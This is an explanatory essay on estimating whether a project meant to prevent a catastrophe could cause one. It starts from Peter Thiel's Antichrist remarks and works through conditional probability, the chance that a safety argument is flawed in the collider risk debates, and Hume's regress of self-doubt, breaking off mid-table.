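# Estimating the risk that a project meant to prevent a catastrophe will cause one

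## The objection and what it asks

A project meant to prevent a catastrophe can cause one. Scientists who grow a virus to prepare a vaccine may let it escape, and a state that arms itself to deter an attack may frighten a rival into attacking first. Anyone planning such work has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is if the work goes ahead and how likely it is if it doesn't. The problem has come up in particle physics, virology, nuclear strategy, asteroid defence and artificial intelligence (AI), and the methods for handling it come from probability theory, epistemology and ethics.

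In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat raised this problem with the investor Peter Thiel on a New York Times podcast. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments, and he often speaks about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who opposes Christ. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, counts the interview among Thiel's most extensive public remarks on the subject. Thiel described a tyrant who takes over the world by constantly talking about the end of it. Douthat pointed out that such a tyrant would welcome the tools Thiel was paying for, and asked whether it would not be an irony of history if "the man publicly worrying about the Antichrist accidentally hastens his or her arrival". Thiel replied that there were many different scenarios and said "I obviously don't think that that's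 what I'm doing," according to The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a hostile commentary that reproduces the exchange. Douthat said he didn't think so either, and the conversation moved on.

The answer was presumably sincere, but it settles very little, because a man whose work was accidentally hastening the tyrant's arrival would have said the same thing.

Thiel's theory starts from two old novels. Vladimir Solovyov in 1900, and Robert Hugh Benson a few years later, both imagined a charming dictator of the whole world, but neither could explain how he came to power. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now Peter Thiel Ancient Prophecies and Modern Tech*, an interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel said that nuclear weapons now provide an explanation. People who fear the destruction of everything, he argues, will hand power to whoever promises "peace and safety",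 a phrase he takes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel has since applied the theory to climate activists and AI safety researchers. He regards them as unwittingly serving the Antichrist, because the treaties and regulators they ask for are what a world tyrant would need.

Thiel makes much the same accusation against others that Douthat put to him. Thiel says the activists bring on a different catastrophe from the one they work against, while Douthat asked whether Thiel might bring on the one he warns about. Thiel had already granted that this can happen. In *Political Theology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in February 2024, he discussed the *katechon*, the biblical name for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and told the economist Tyler Cowen that "there's always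 a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist". His example was anti-communism, which in his telling began as resistance to one bid for world control and turned after 1989 into a plan to govern the world.

Without the theology, the objection is that an action meant to make a catastrophe less likely could itself cause the catastrophe. The person taking the action therefore needs to estimate how likely that is, and not just say that they don't think they're causing one.

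### Hypocrisy, bad reasoning and harmful projects

People who press this objection tend to run together three complaints that need quite different answers.

Most of the published criticism of Thiel is a charge of hypocrisy. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) reports critics who say the warnings ring hollow from a man who helped build surveillance infrastructure, and USC Dornsife describes him as warning against authoritarian systems while profiting from tools that could enable them. Smiley (2026), who attended his lectures in Nashville, argues in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that his wealth, influence and technology make him a top candidate for the Antichrist. Even if all of this is fair, it has no bearing on whether frightened populations would accept a world government.

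The charge matters a little when an audience is taking the advocate's word for something. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, while allowing that the theology may be sincere. The resemblance is a good reason to give Thiel's testimony less weight and examine his arguments more closely, but not to think the conclusion false.

A second complaint is that the advocate's reasoning is wrong. Cowen suggested to Thiel in 2024 that the much greater danger was a collapse into "disorderly feudalism". He said the United States was becoming more federal and that it was hard to picture any single power ruling even the Middle East. Thiel answered that he would have agreed just after the attacks of September 2001, when everyone expected chaotic terrorism, but the Patriot Act and far closer monitoring of people and money followed instead. One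 example doesn't settle who is right. If Cowen is, though, a campaign to weaken international institutions targets the wrong danger and may increase the real one, even if it is carried out perfectly and nobody misuses anything. Such a serious flaw in the reasoning behind a risk estimate is an argument failure.

Douthat's own question differs from both of these. He was willing to suppose that the danger was real and that Thiel had described it correctly, but he worried that the work itself might raise the risk, because software built for one government is still there when the next one takes over. To support that charge, a critic has to show what the work changes by comparing the world that has it with the world that doesn't.

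### How a project backfires

A project backfires when it was supposed to lower a risk and leaves it higher than it would have been. There are five main ways for this to happen:

- By accident, as when researchers collect dangerous viruses in order to prepare vaccines and one of the viruses infects a laboratory worker.
- By spreading dangerous means. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the case of a newcomer who publicises a technology's potential as a weapon, hoping for countermeasures, and so brings it to the attention of people who want the weapon.
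- By provoking rivals. Thiel wondered in the Cowen interview whether an American lead in AI might convince China that time was against it, so that it invaded Taiwan within a year or two instead of waiting a decade.
- By creating false security, as when a levee stops the ordinary floods, people build houses behind it, and the flood that finally comes over the top does more damage than any before.
- By displacing better efforts. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, thinks that by announcing its research it delayed anyone else in its community from starting a similar project.

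Some of these harms are harder to quantify than others. Laboratories can keep records of accidents, but a better project that never started leaves no record, and a rival's motives may stay secret for decades. An estimate based only on recorded harms will therefore probably be too low.

The size of the possible harm also varies between fields. 80,000 Hours contrasts protective work with writing a novel, where an author who finds no publisher has only wasted some time. Work on a neglected and important problem can do more harm than that, because the influence that lets a project help also lets it do damage. The organisation expects the most unintended harm in fields where feedback is poor, experts disagree, information is sensitive or groups are in conflict. It also expects more harm in fields where things are already going unexpectedly well, since a random disturbance there is more likely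 to make things worse. Attempts to prevent a global catastrophe tend to have several of these features. Their feedback is about as poor as it can be, because when no catastrophe happens, observers can't tell whether the project prevented one or none was coming.

### The risk with the project and the risk without it

The comparison uses conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. Write P(C | project) for the probability of the catastrophe C if the project goes ahead, and P(C | no project) for its probability otherwise. The second number is the baseline risk. The effect of the project on the risk is the difference:

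effect = P(C | project) − P(C | no project)

A negative result means the project lowers the risk, and a positive result means the project raises it. The sign of the effect is whether the result is negative or positive, whatever its size.

Douthat asked whether the Antichrist would use Palantir's tools. That concerns the probability that the tools get used *given* a tyranny, and the answer is surely yes. The objection depends on the probability of a tyranny given the tools, compared with its probability without them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world tyranny this century is 2% whether or not anybody builds the software now, because a tyrant who lacked it would have it built. Then every tyrant uses such software, and its early builders have added nothing to the risk, though they may have made the tyranny harder to end, which is a separate harm. Now suppose that the software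 makes it easier to seize power, so that the chance is 3% with it and 2% without. The builders have then raised the risk by half. The tyrant would use the software in both cases, so the answer to Douthat's question doesn't show whether building it raised the risk.

The baseline is therefore a claim about what other people would otherwise do, which is easy to forget when the direct effects of the work look good. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The first aid is better than leaving the person in the road. But a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees the student helping and doesn't call, so the patient ends up worse off than if the student had stayed away. This comparison is still incomplete, because the ambulance is now free to go to someone else who may need it more.

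Reading these probabilities straight off the historical record can be misleading. Towns with high flood walls have probably had more floods than towns without them, because people build walls where rivers flood. The probability of a flood given a wall is therefore high in the record, even though the walls work. The right comparison is between the same town in the same year with and without its wall. Nobody ever observes both, so we always have to infer at least one of the two probabilities.

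A single project can also turn out in more than one way. Take a baseline risk of 10%. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of working, which would cut the risk to 8%, and a 20% chance of backfiring, which would raise it to 14%. The risk with the project is then

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 14% = 9.2%

which is a little better than the baseline, in spite of a one-in-five chance of doing harm. If a backfire would raise the risk to 20%, the same sum gives 10.4% and the project is worse than nothing. Its chance of backfiring hasn't moved. "This will probably help" is true of both versions, and so it can't be enough to justify going ahead. (For any given sizes of benefit and harm there is some chance of backfire at which the two cancel, the break-even backfire probability.)

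Expected value extends this from probabilities to stakes by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100,000 without the project, 92,000 with the milder version and 104,000 with the harsher one. The catastrophe will actually kill either a million people or nobody, and the expected numbers are a way to rank the options before anyone knows which. People disagree about whether this is the right way to rank them when the losses are enormous and the probabilities tiny.

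### Whether the numbers mean anything

Thiel is skeptical of this kind of estimate. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, he said that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, are hard to measure probabilistically "because we only have one world". When Cowen asked which variables he watched to judge whether the West would muddle through, Thiel said he didn't think it was "a really empirical question".

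The objector is right that nobody can count how often worlds end. But a probability can also express how confident a person is about a single event, and we can check people who state such probabilities by measuring their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen, and likewise at 30% or 90%. The check covers all of a forecaster's judgements together, so each event can be unique.

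The check is weak for catastrophes. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If 1% was correct, this record had about a 37% chance of occurring. If the true figure was 2%, so that the forecaster was underestimating every danger by half, it still had about a 13% chance. Even a hundred forecasts barely distinguish the two cases, and at one in a million the check is hopeless. In practice people have to assume that somebody who is well calibrated about elections and epidemics is also roughly well calibrated about the end of the world, and that assumption could easily be false.

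Declining to give numbers doesn't avoid the judgement, however. Later in the same interview, Thiel compared the risks anyway when he said that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist" than about Armageddon. His stated reason was that no one else was worried about it. That is a reason to think one more worried person would be useful, but it is little evidence of how probable a world tyranny is. A rough pair of percentages would have made this gap in his reasoning easier to see.

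### Doing nothing

The baseline risk of doing nothing is also an estimate, with the same sources of error as any other, so inaction is not safe by default and the burden of proof does not fall only on whoever wants to act. A person who relies on that estimate to justify doing nothing can be badly wrong. Thiel makes a similar point, telling his Hoover interviewer that some technologies are dangerous but that it is "even more dangerous not to do them", because a society without growth turns into a fight over fixed shares and drifts towards autocracy. His prediction is contestable, but a prediction of what happens if people hold back is the right kind of answer.

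A less speculative case comes from medicine. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that infections fell sharply when doctors washed their hands. According to 80,000 Hours, he quarrelled with his colleagues and came to look like a crank, his hospital gave up the practice, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. The doctors who went back to their old habits may not have felt they were running a risk.

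In the milder of the two worked examples, refusing the project for fear of the one-in-five chance that it backfires leaves the expected death toll 8,000 higher than going ahead would. Many ethical traditions hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and someone who accepts this may still refuse. But this distinction affects only how much each death should count against the decision, not how many deaths to expect.

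Stopping might also make a catastrophe more likely, so "you might be making it worse" is not enough reason to stop. The decision requires estimating both the probability that continuing makes things worse and the probability that stopping does. The objection may also fail to reach the people who most need to hear it. 80,000 Hours expects its own warnings about accidental harm to have the most influence on readers who are already cautious and need them least. If those readers drop out and the work goes ahead anyway, less careful people will be doing it.

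## The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Planners of a risky project rarely estimate P(C | project) themselves. Usually a group of experts examines the project and writes a safety report in which they argue for a very small number. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that this number is the probability of the catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*, not the overall probability of the catastrophe. Experts can add a back-up in case one step of the argument fails, but they can't allow for a mistake they don't know they have made.

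Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound, so that "not A" is an argument failure. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The experts supply P(X | A), and the reader has to supply the rest. Suppose the experts give one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks disaster unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The sum is

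P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the experts had written "one in a trillion", or "impossible", the answer would still be about one in a million. And if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

### Where arguments fail

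Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, the model applies that science to the case in hand, and the calculations get numbers out of the model. A theory or model doesn't have to be true, only adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is wrong about electrons but will do for most asteroids. The argument is sound if all three parts hold:

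P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

For instance, with 99.9% confidence in the theory and 99% in each of the others, P(A) is about 97.9%, so the chance that the argument fails is about 2%.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. His theory was wrong because it left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was unknown in his day. The American physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation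 error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. Castle Bravo is probably the most relevant example for a safety report, since capable people were doing hard science and knew the stakes were high.

It is harder to estimate how often this happens. Ord and colleagues started from retractions. Journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. For arithmetic errors, they used studies of hospitals, where staff have good reason to be careful because a wrong dose can kill. The studies found errors in 1.2% to 31% of drug charts, with a median of roughly 5% of administrations. Between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, which makes a dose error rate of about 1% to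 2%. Risk analysts presumably do better than ward staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and Ord and colleagues chose one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

*Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000, nearly ten times the raw rate of 2008. But Ord and colleagues assumed that most retractions (62%) came from honest mistakes, and larger reviews have found a smaller share. *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* cites a review of 2,047 retracted papers that traced 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* puts data errors without misconduct at 14.9%. If about a fifth of retractions are honest mistakes, the newer rate comes to a little over one such mistake in 10,000 papers. That is surely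 too low as a rate of serious flaws, because a flaw leads to a retraction only if somebody notices it and a journal acts on it. The rate also comes from medicine, and physics may be more reliable. One in a thousand is therefore a guess that the data support only loosely.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The best-documented case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State built to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it started, the press began discussing the idea that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

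Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm, which is the standard argument that colliders are safe. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) found weaknesses in this argument. The Moon's survival showed only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years was below about one in a thousand. The survival of the stars gave a far lower limit, but the collisions there differ from those in a collider. Two beams meet head-on in a collider, so a strangelet might be almost at rest when it forms. One made by a cosmic ray hitting a star would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it could do any harm.

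They therefore counted only the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. They estimated how many heavy nuclei cosmic rays contain and how often such nuclei collide. The galaxy's magnetic field would trap any slow strangelets where they were made until a new star swept them up. A strangelet would then convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so strangelets must be very rare. The estimated chance of RHIC making a dangerous one was therefore below 2 in a billion per year.

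Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. With their hospital-based guess of one in a thousand per step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 3%.

One of the steps did turn out to be weak. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety report for Brookhaven, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues noted that a strangelet might decay after about a ten-millionth of a second. It would never reach a star, but one made at RHIC could last long enough to cause a catastrophe. On that assumption, they wrote, the bound "evaporates". They thought the assumption far-fetched and based their case on theory. A disaster would require several unlikely things at once: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it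 had to last and be negatively charged, and the collider had to be able to make them.

The physicist Adrian Kent was the most persistent critic of these reports. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked whether the bounds from astronomy were small enough to reassure anyone, as their authors had first suggested. He did not take up the theoretical case. The bound of Dar and colleagues comes to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. Multiplied by six billion people, that is up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Brookhaven bounds allows up to 60,000. No government would license an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. This multiplication is the ordinary way to calculate expected deaths, though De Rújula called it "absurd" in New Scientist.

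Kent also caught both groups misreading their own numbers. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that period the bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to one destroyed Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism, though he complains that Brookhaven did not try to get fresh authorisation on the revised case.

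To estimate how small a risk would be acceptable, Kent started from British guidelines for nuclear waste, which aim to bring risks that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, the equivalent is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count. Kent concedes that the benefits of research might justify relaxing this very demanding standard. Kent also states more clearly than most of the people who quote the 120 deaths that the figures are upper bounds, and that everything in the two analyses is consistent with a true risk of zero. Kent suggests asking whether one would still go ahead if the bound were the true risk. If not, the case for going ahead has to rest on more than the bound.

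### The flaw that lasted five years

Before RHIC began its collisions in 2000, the Brookhaven report had also dealt with vacuum decay, the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision could tip it into another. A bubble of the new state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The report estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Since RHIC would add only 2 × 10¹¹, the report concluded that the chance of its triggering a decay was at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

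After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than the report had assumed, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check would find that their own region had survived. Nor could they see it happening elsewhere, because the expanding bubble of vacuum decay would reach them at the same time as the light from it.

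They offered a replacement bound. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to set one off, they put the annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². This bound, which they called "reassuringly small", is more than twenty-four orders of magnitude weaker than the one it replaced when both cover the same ten years.

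The flaw was real, but it matters only for vacuum decay. The survival of Mars or of a distant old star is good evidence against strangelets and black holes, since people on Earth would normally have lived to see such a body destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom make this point.

Kent then challenged their correction too. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that a planet formed late has the same chance of surviving its next billion years as one formed early, so we can't infer the rate of catastrophes from the Earth's age. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works only for a catastrophe that could ruin a region of space before any planet had formed there. Vacuum decay is arguably such a catastrophe, so Kent's objection may not weaken the argument much in the case where it was most needed. Kent also noted that on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven figures support a factor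 of ten, not a thousand. The published version of Kent's paper mistakenly doubled the most cautious of the Brookhaven bounds, and Kent added a note about the error in 2015 after a reader queried it.

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The collider did not destroy the Earth, which is consistent with the experts' bound but equally consistent with a risk of one in a million.

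### Black holes at CERN

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the argument for safety kept changing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later two teams of theorists showed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction, might make one if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report said that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists expected on theoretical grounds but had never observed. In 2004 one of the pioneers of the theory cast doubt on Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned more work.

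Johnson reads this as CERN looking for an argument to support a conclusion it had already reached, and quotes CERN's John Ellis calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". The sequence shows that a confident safety argument can fail within two years. But Johnson goes too far in saying that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, still put it first and added other arguments in case it failed. If black holes didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would long ago have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where any harm they did would already be visible. If they were stable and neutral as well, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues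 praise this structure because each argument is needed only if the ones before it have failed.

Ellis and colleagues also remarked that the equivalent of a hundred thousand LHC programmes had already occurred naturally on Earth, "and the planet still exists". Tegmark and Bostrom had published an objection to this kind of reasoning three years earlier, but the evidence from distant stars doesn't depend on that reasoning.

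Ord and colleagues then asked what a reader would have to believe to find the LHC acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and so must P(X | not A) × P(not A). They assumed the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing, a tenth of their usual figure. P(X | not A) must then be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that it was that low, and concluded that the report should not be the final word.

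### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The formula makes P(X) a weighted average of two probabilities, so doubt about an argument always moves the estimate towards P(X | not A). When the experts' figure is extremely low, nearly any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. When their figure is extremely high, doubt usually lowers it. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid is 99.9999% certain to hit the Earth, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and the chance of a hit is 50% if it is. The overall chance of a hit drops to 99.95%, and the chance of a miss rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000. The same doubt would hardly change an estimate of 10%, so the method matters for collider reports but not much for weather forecasts.

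Everything then turns on P(X | not A), which hardly anybody knows how to estimate. Here is the original example again, with a reported risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Resulting probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
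| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

One thing that can be said is that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the machine dangerous. It puts the reader back where they would have been without the argument. Jaffe and colleagues insisted on this about strangelets: the assumptions that break the bounds from astronomy do nothing to make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that the flaws in those bounds left the theoretical case untouched. So P(X | not A) should be roughly the probability a well-informed person would give to the disaster before reading the report, and for a planet-eating strangelet that could be far below 0.15%. One in a thousand may look like a modest number to choose in ignorance, but it is a large probability for something so specific, and most of the disasters that people can dream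 up deserve much less. (Ord and colleagues have a separate reply to the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil.)

However, anyone who claims that P(X | not A) is tiny needs an argument for it, and that argument could also be flawed. Almost every paper in the collider dispute, including papers by the critics, contained a mistake that a later reader pointed out, and none of the mistakes revealed a real danger. This suggests that P(not A) is higher than one in a thousand and that P(X | not A) is fairly low, though half a dozen papers on two machines is weak evidence for either.

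The two probabilities also have to refer to the same kind of flaw. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of their statistical results, mostly of rounding and transcription. Johnson restates this as one in ten *articles* and offers it as a possible error rate for the LHC report. If rounding errors count as flaws, P(X | not A) has to be tiny, because a rounding error almost never hides a catastrophe. Combining the error rate for trivial mistakes with the danger of grave ones overstates the risk. Johnson does acknowledge that a mistaken report would not imply a dangerous machine, and treats the result as an upper limit on the risk.

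Lawyers have taken up the method more readily than physicists. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recommended it to judges deciding whether to stop an experiment, and noted that even a retraction rate of 6.3 in 100,000 is significant when a mistake would destroy the Earth. By 2017 Johnson preferred that courts judge such risks qualitatively, by looking at who wrote the safety report, what they stood to gain and how complicated their reasoning was. These factors are in effect clues to P(A), so the proposal applies the same idea without calculating a probability.

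CERN instead stopped giving probabilities. Its chief science officer said in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not as very small. Johnson also reports a talk in which one of the LHC report's authors gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that a certain white dwarf star would have survived if the LHC's black holes were dangerous. Neither number helps much, because even if P(X | A) were truly zero, the second term of the formula would not change.

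### Two arguments instead of one

The case for a protective project rests on two arguments, that it will lower the risk of a catastrophe and that it won't cause that catastrophe itself, and either can be wrong. A collider's safety report only has to show that the danger is negligible, because a collider isn't built to save lives.

Suppose the designers of a project calculate that it will cut the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A safety report puts the chance that the project causes the catastrophe at one in a billion. Taken at face value, the benefit is 100,000 times the harm. Now allow a 1% chance that the safety argument is flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it is:

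harm ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The whole benefit is gone, and neither of the added figures is outlandish. A 1% failure rate is the top of the range that Ord and colleagues took from retractions. A 1% chance of disaster might be reasonable for a project that handles something known to be lethal, such as a virus, but it would be far too high for a strangelet.

The argument for the benefit needs the same treatment. Write B for the event that it is sound, b for the cut in risk if it is and b′ for the cut if it isn't. Write h and h′ for the chance that the project causes the catastrophe when the safety argument is sound and when it is flawed. For small probabilities,

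change in risk ≈ [P(A) h + P(not A) h′] − [P(B) b + P(not B) b′]

If the benefit argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the project does no good in that case, the expected benefit falls to 9 in 100,000 and the project now raises the risk by 1 in 100,000 overall. This 10% doubt reduces the expected benefit by only a tenth, whereas the 1% doubt about safety multiplied the expected harm by 100,000, because the safety claim was so much more extreme. The benefit if the argument is flawed, b′, needn't be zero. It could be larger than b if the designers had been too cautious, or negative if, for example, the project provoked a rival in a way that nobody had considered.

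The argument that the project will work and the argument that it is safe may well fail together, since the same people often write both, and a team that misunderstands a virus will probably be wrong about both the vaccine and the containment. This doesn't change the sum above, because expected benefits and harms add up the same way whether or not the failures are linked. But someone who finds a serious mistake in one argument should trust the other less.

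In this example, reducing the reported risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk. Halving the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, perhaps through independent checks, would roughly halve the expected harm.

A fixed limit on risk, like Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ per year, is also the wrong test for a protective project. Suppose both arguments in the example were sound and the catastrophe would kill all of the world's roughly eight billion people. The project would then save about 800,000 lives in expectation and cause about eight deaths, yet Kent's limit would forbid it. Kent drew up the limit for physics experiments, and accepted that even for those, a small chance of saving many lives could be weighed against the risk.

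## Whether self-doubt undermines itself

The argument-failure formula requires an estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed. When planners apply it to their own project, the people making that estimate may be the ones who made the mistake. Perhaps nobody can coherently put a probability on their own error. Or perhaps they can, but then have to doubt that probability, and then doubt the doubt, until they have no estimate left to act on.

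The charge of incoherence has some merit. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that a virus can't escape from the laboratory, but also thinks there is a 5% chance of being wrong about this. These numbers contradict each other, because being 99% sure leaves only a 1% chance of being wrong. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush discusses a case with the same figures in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and points out an awkward consequence. The 5% doubt should make the planner less confident, but a planner who can't coherently hold that doubt while 99% sure seems to have no reason to become less confident.

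Self-doubt involves no contradiction when it is about the argument rather than the conclusion, as it often is. A planner can see a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the safety report and still put the chance of an escape at one in a million, if hardly any such flaw would let the virus out. Doubt about the conclusion itself becomes coherent once planners treat their own reliability as a fact about the world that they can investigate. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, imagines an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer, and who then reads research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The eyewitness can be 95% sure even if people that sure are right less than 95% of the time, but the mismatch is a reason to change the 95%.

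### Hume's regress

The worry about never being able to stop is old. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume began with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people misapply them. He argued that anyone who reasons should therefore keep "a kind of history" of how often their reasoning has gone wrong, and trust their answer only as far as that history allows. Millican's Oxford lecture notes, *Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason* (2025), give a numerical example. Someone who has solved about 95% of quadratic equations correctly in the past will lose £1,000 if their answer to a new one is wrong. It would be prudent for them to pay up to £50 for insurance, however obvious the answer looks.

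So far this is good advice. But the 95% is also a judgment made by a fallible mind, so Hume thought it needed correcting too, and that the correction needed correcting in turn. Each correction weakens the original belief a little. Hume concluded that the process must end in "a total extinction of belief and evidence", because "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

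Hume thought that the reasoning was sound but that nobody could sincerely accept its conclusion, since nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe. He thought that after a second correction or so, the reasoning becomes too strained to move anyone. He was probably right about the psychology, but this doesn't help a planner who wants to know whether the remaining confidence is justified, because a reckless planner's confidence would survive in the same way.

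### Why belief survives

Millican objects that the corrections need not go downwards. Someone who estimates their success rate at 95% may well be mistaken, but the true figure could as easily be 97% as 93%. Hume's own example suggests this too, since his mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over a proof, and again when his friends approve it.

A flaw in the reasoning does not make the conclusion false. As with safety reports, doubt about the reasoning moves the estimate towards what the person would have believed without that reasoning. If that is 50%, then even endless corrections of the same size would move the solver's estimate from 95% towards 50%, not to zero.

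People can be unsure how reliable they are without this affecting a single decision. Suppose the solver's true success rate is equally likely to be 91% or 99%. The chance of being right about the next equation is

0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 99% = 95%

and the insurance is still worth £50. If the solver doubts those equal weights as well, averaging again gives one number again. Some of Hume's defenders, according to Millican, concede that the doubts needn't lower the estimate, and say instead that they spread it out until it is completely unspecific. But even an estimate that ranges evenly from 0 to 100% has an average, 50%, and someone who has to bet once can use it.

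The spread of possible rates does matter when the same unknown rate applies many times. Suppose a laboratory's chance of an accident is either zero or 2% a year, with equal probability. For a single year, this is equivalent to a 1% chance. Over 50 years, a steady 1% rate gives a 39.5% chance of at least one accident, while the uncertain rate gives 31.8%, because there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's rate is zero. The spread also affects how much the laboratory could learn by collecting more data before deciding.

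Hume's arithmetic fails too. Grant, for the sake of argument, that every new doubt lowers belief, so that we multiply by one reliability after another. The result depends on how quickly the doubts shrink:

| Corrections so far | A doubt of 5% every time | Doubts of 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 … | Doubts of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% | 91% |
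| 20 | 36% | 49% | 90% |
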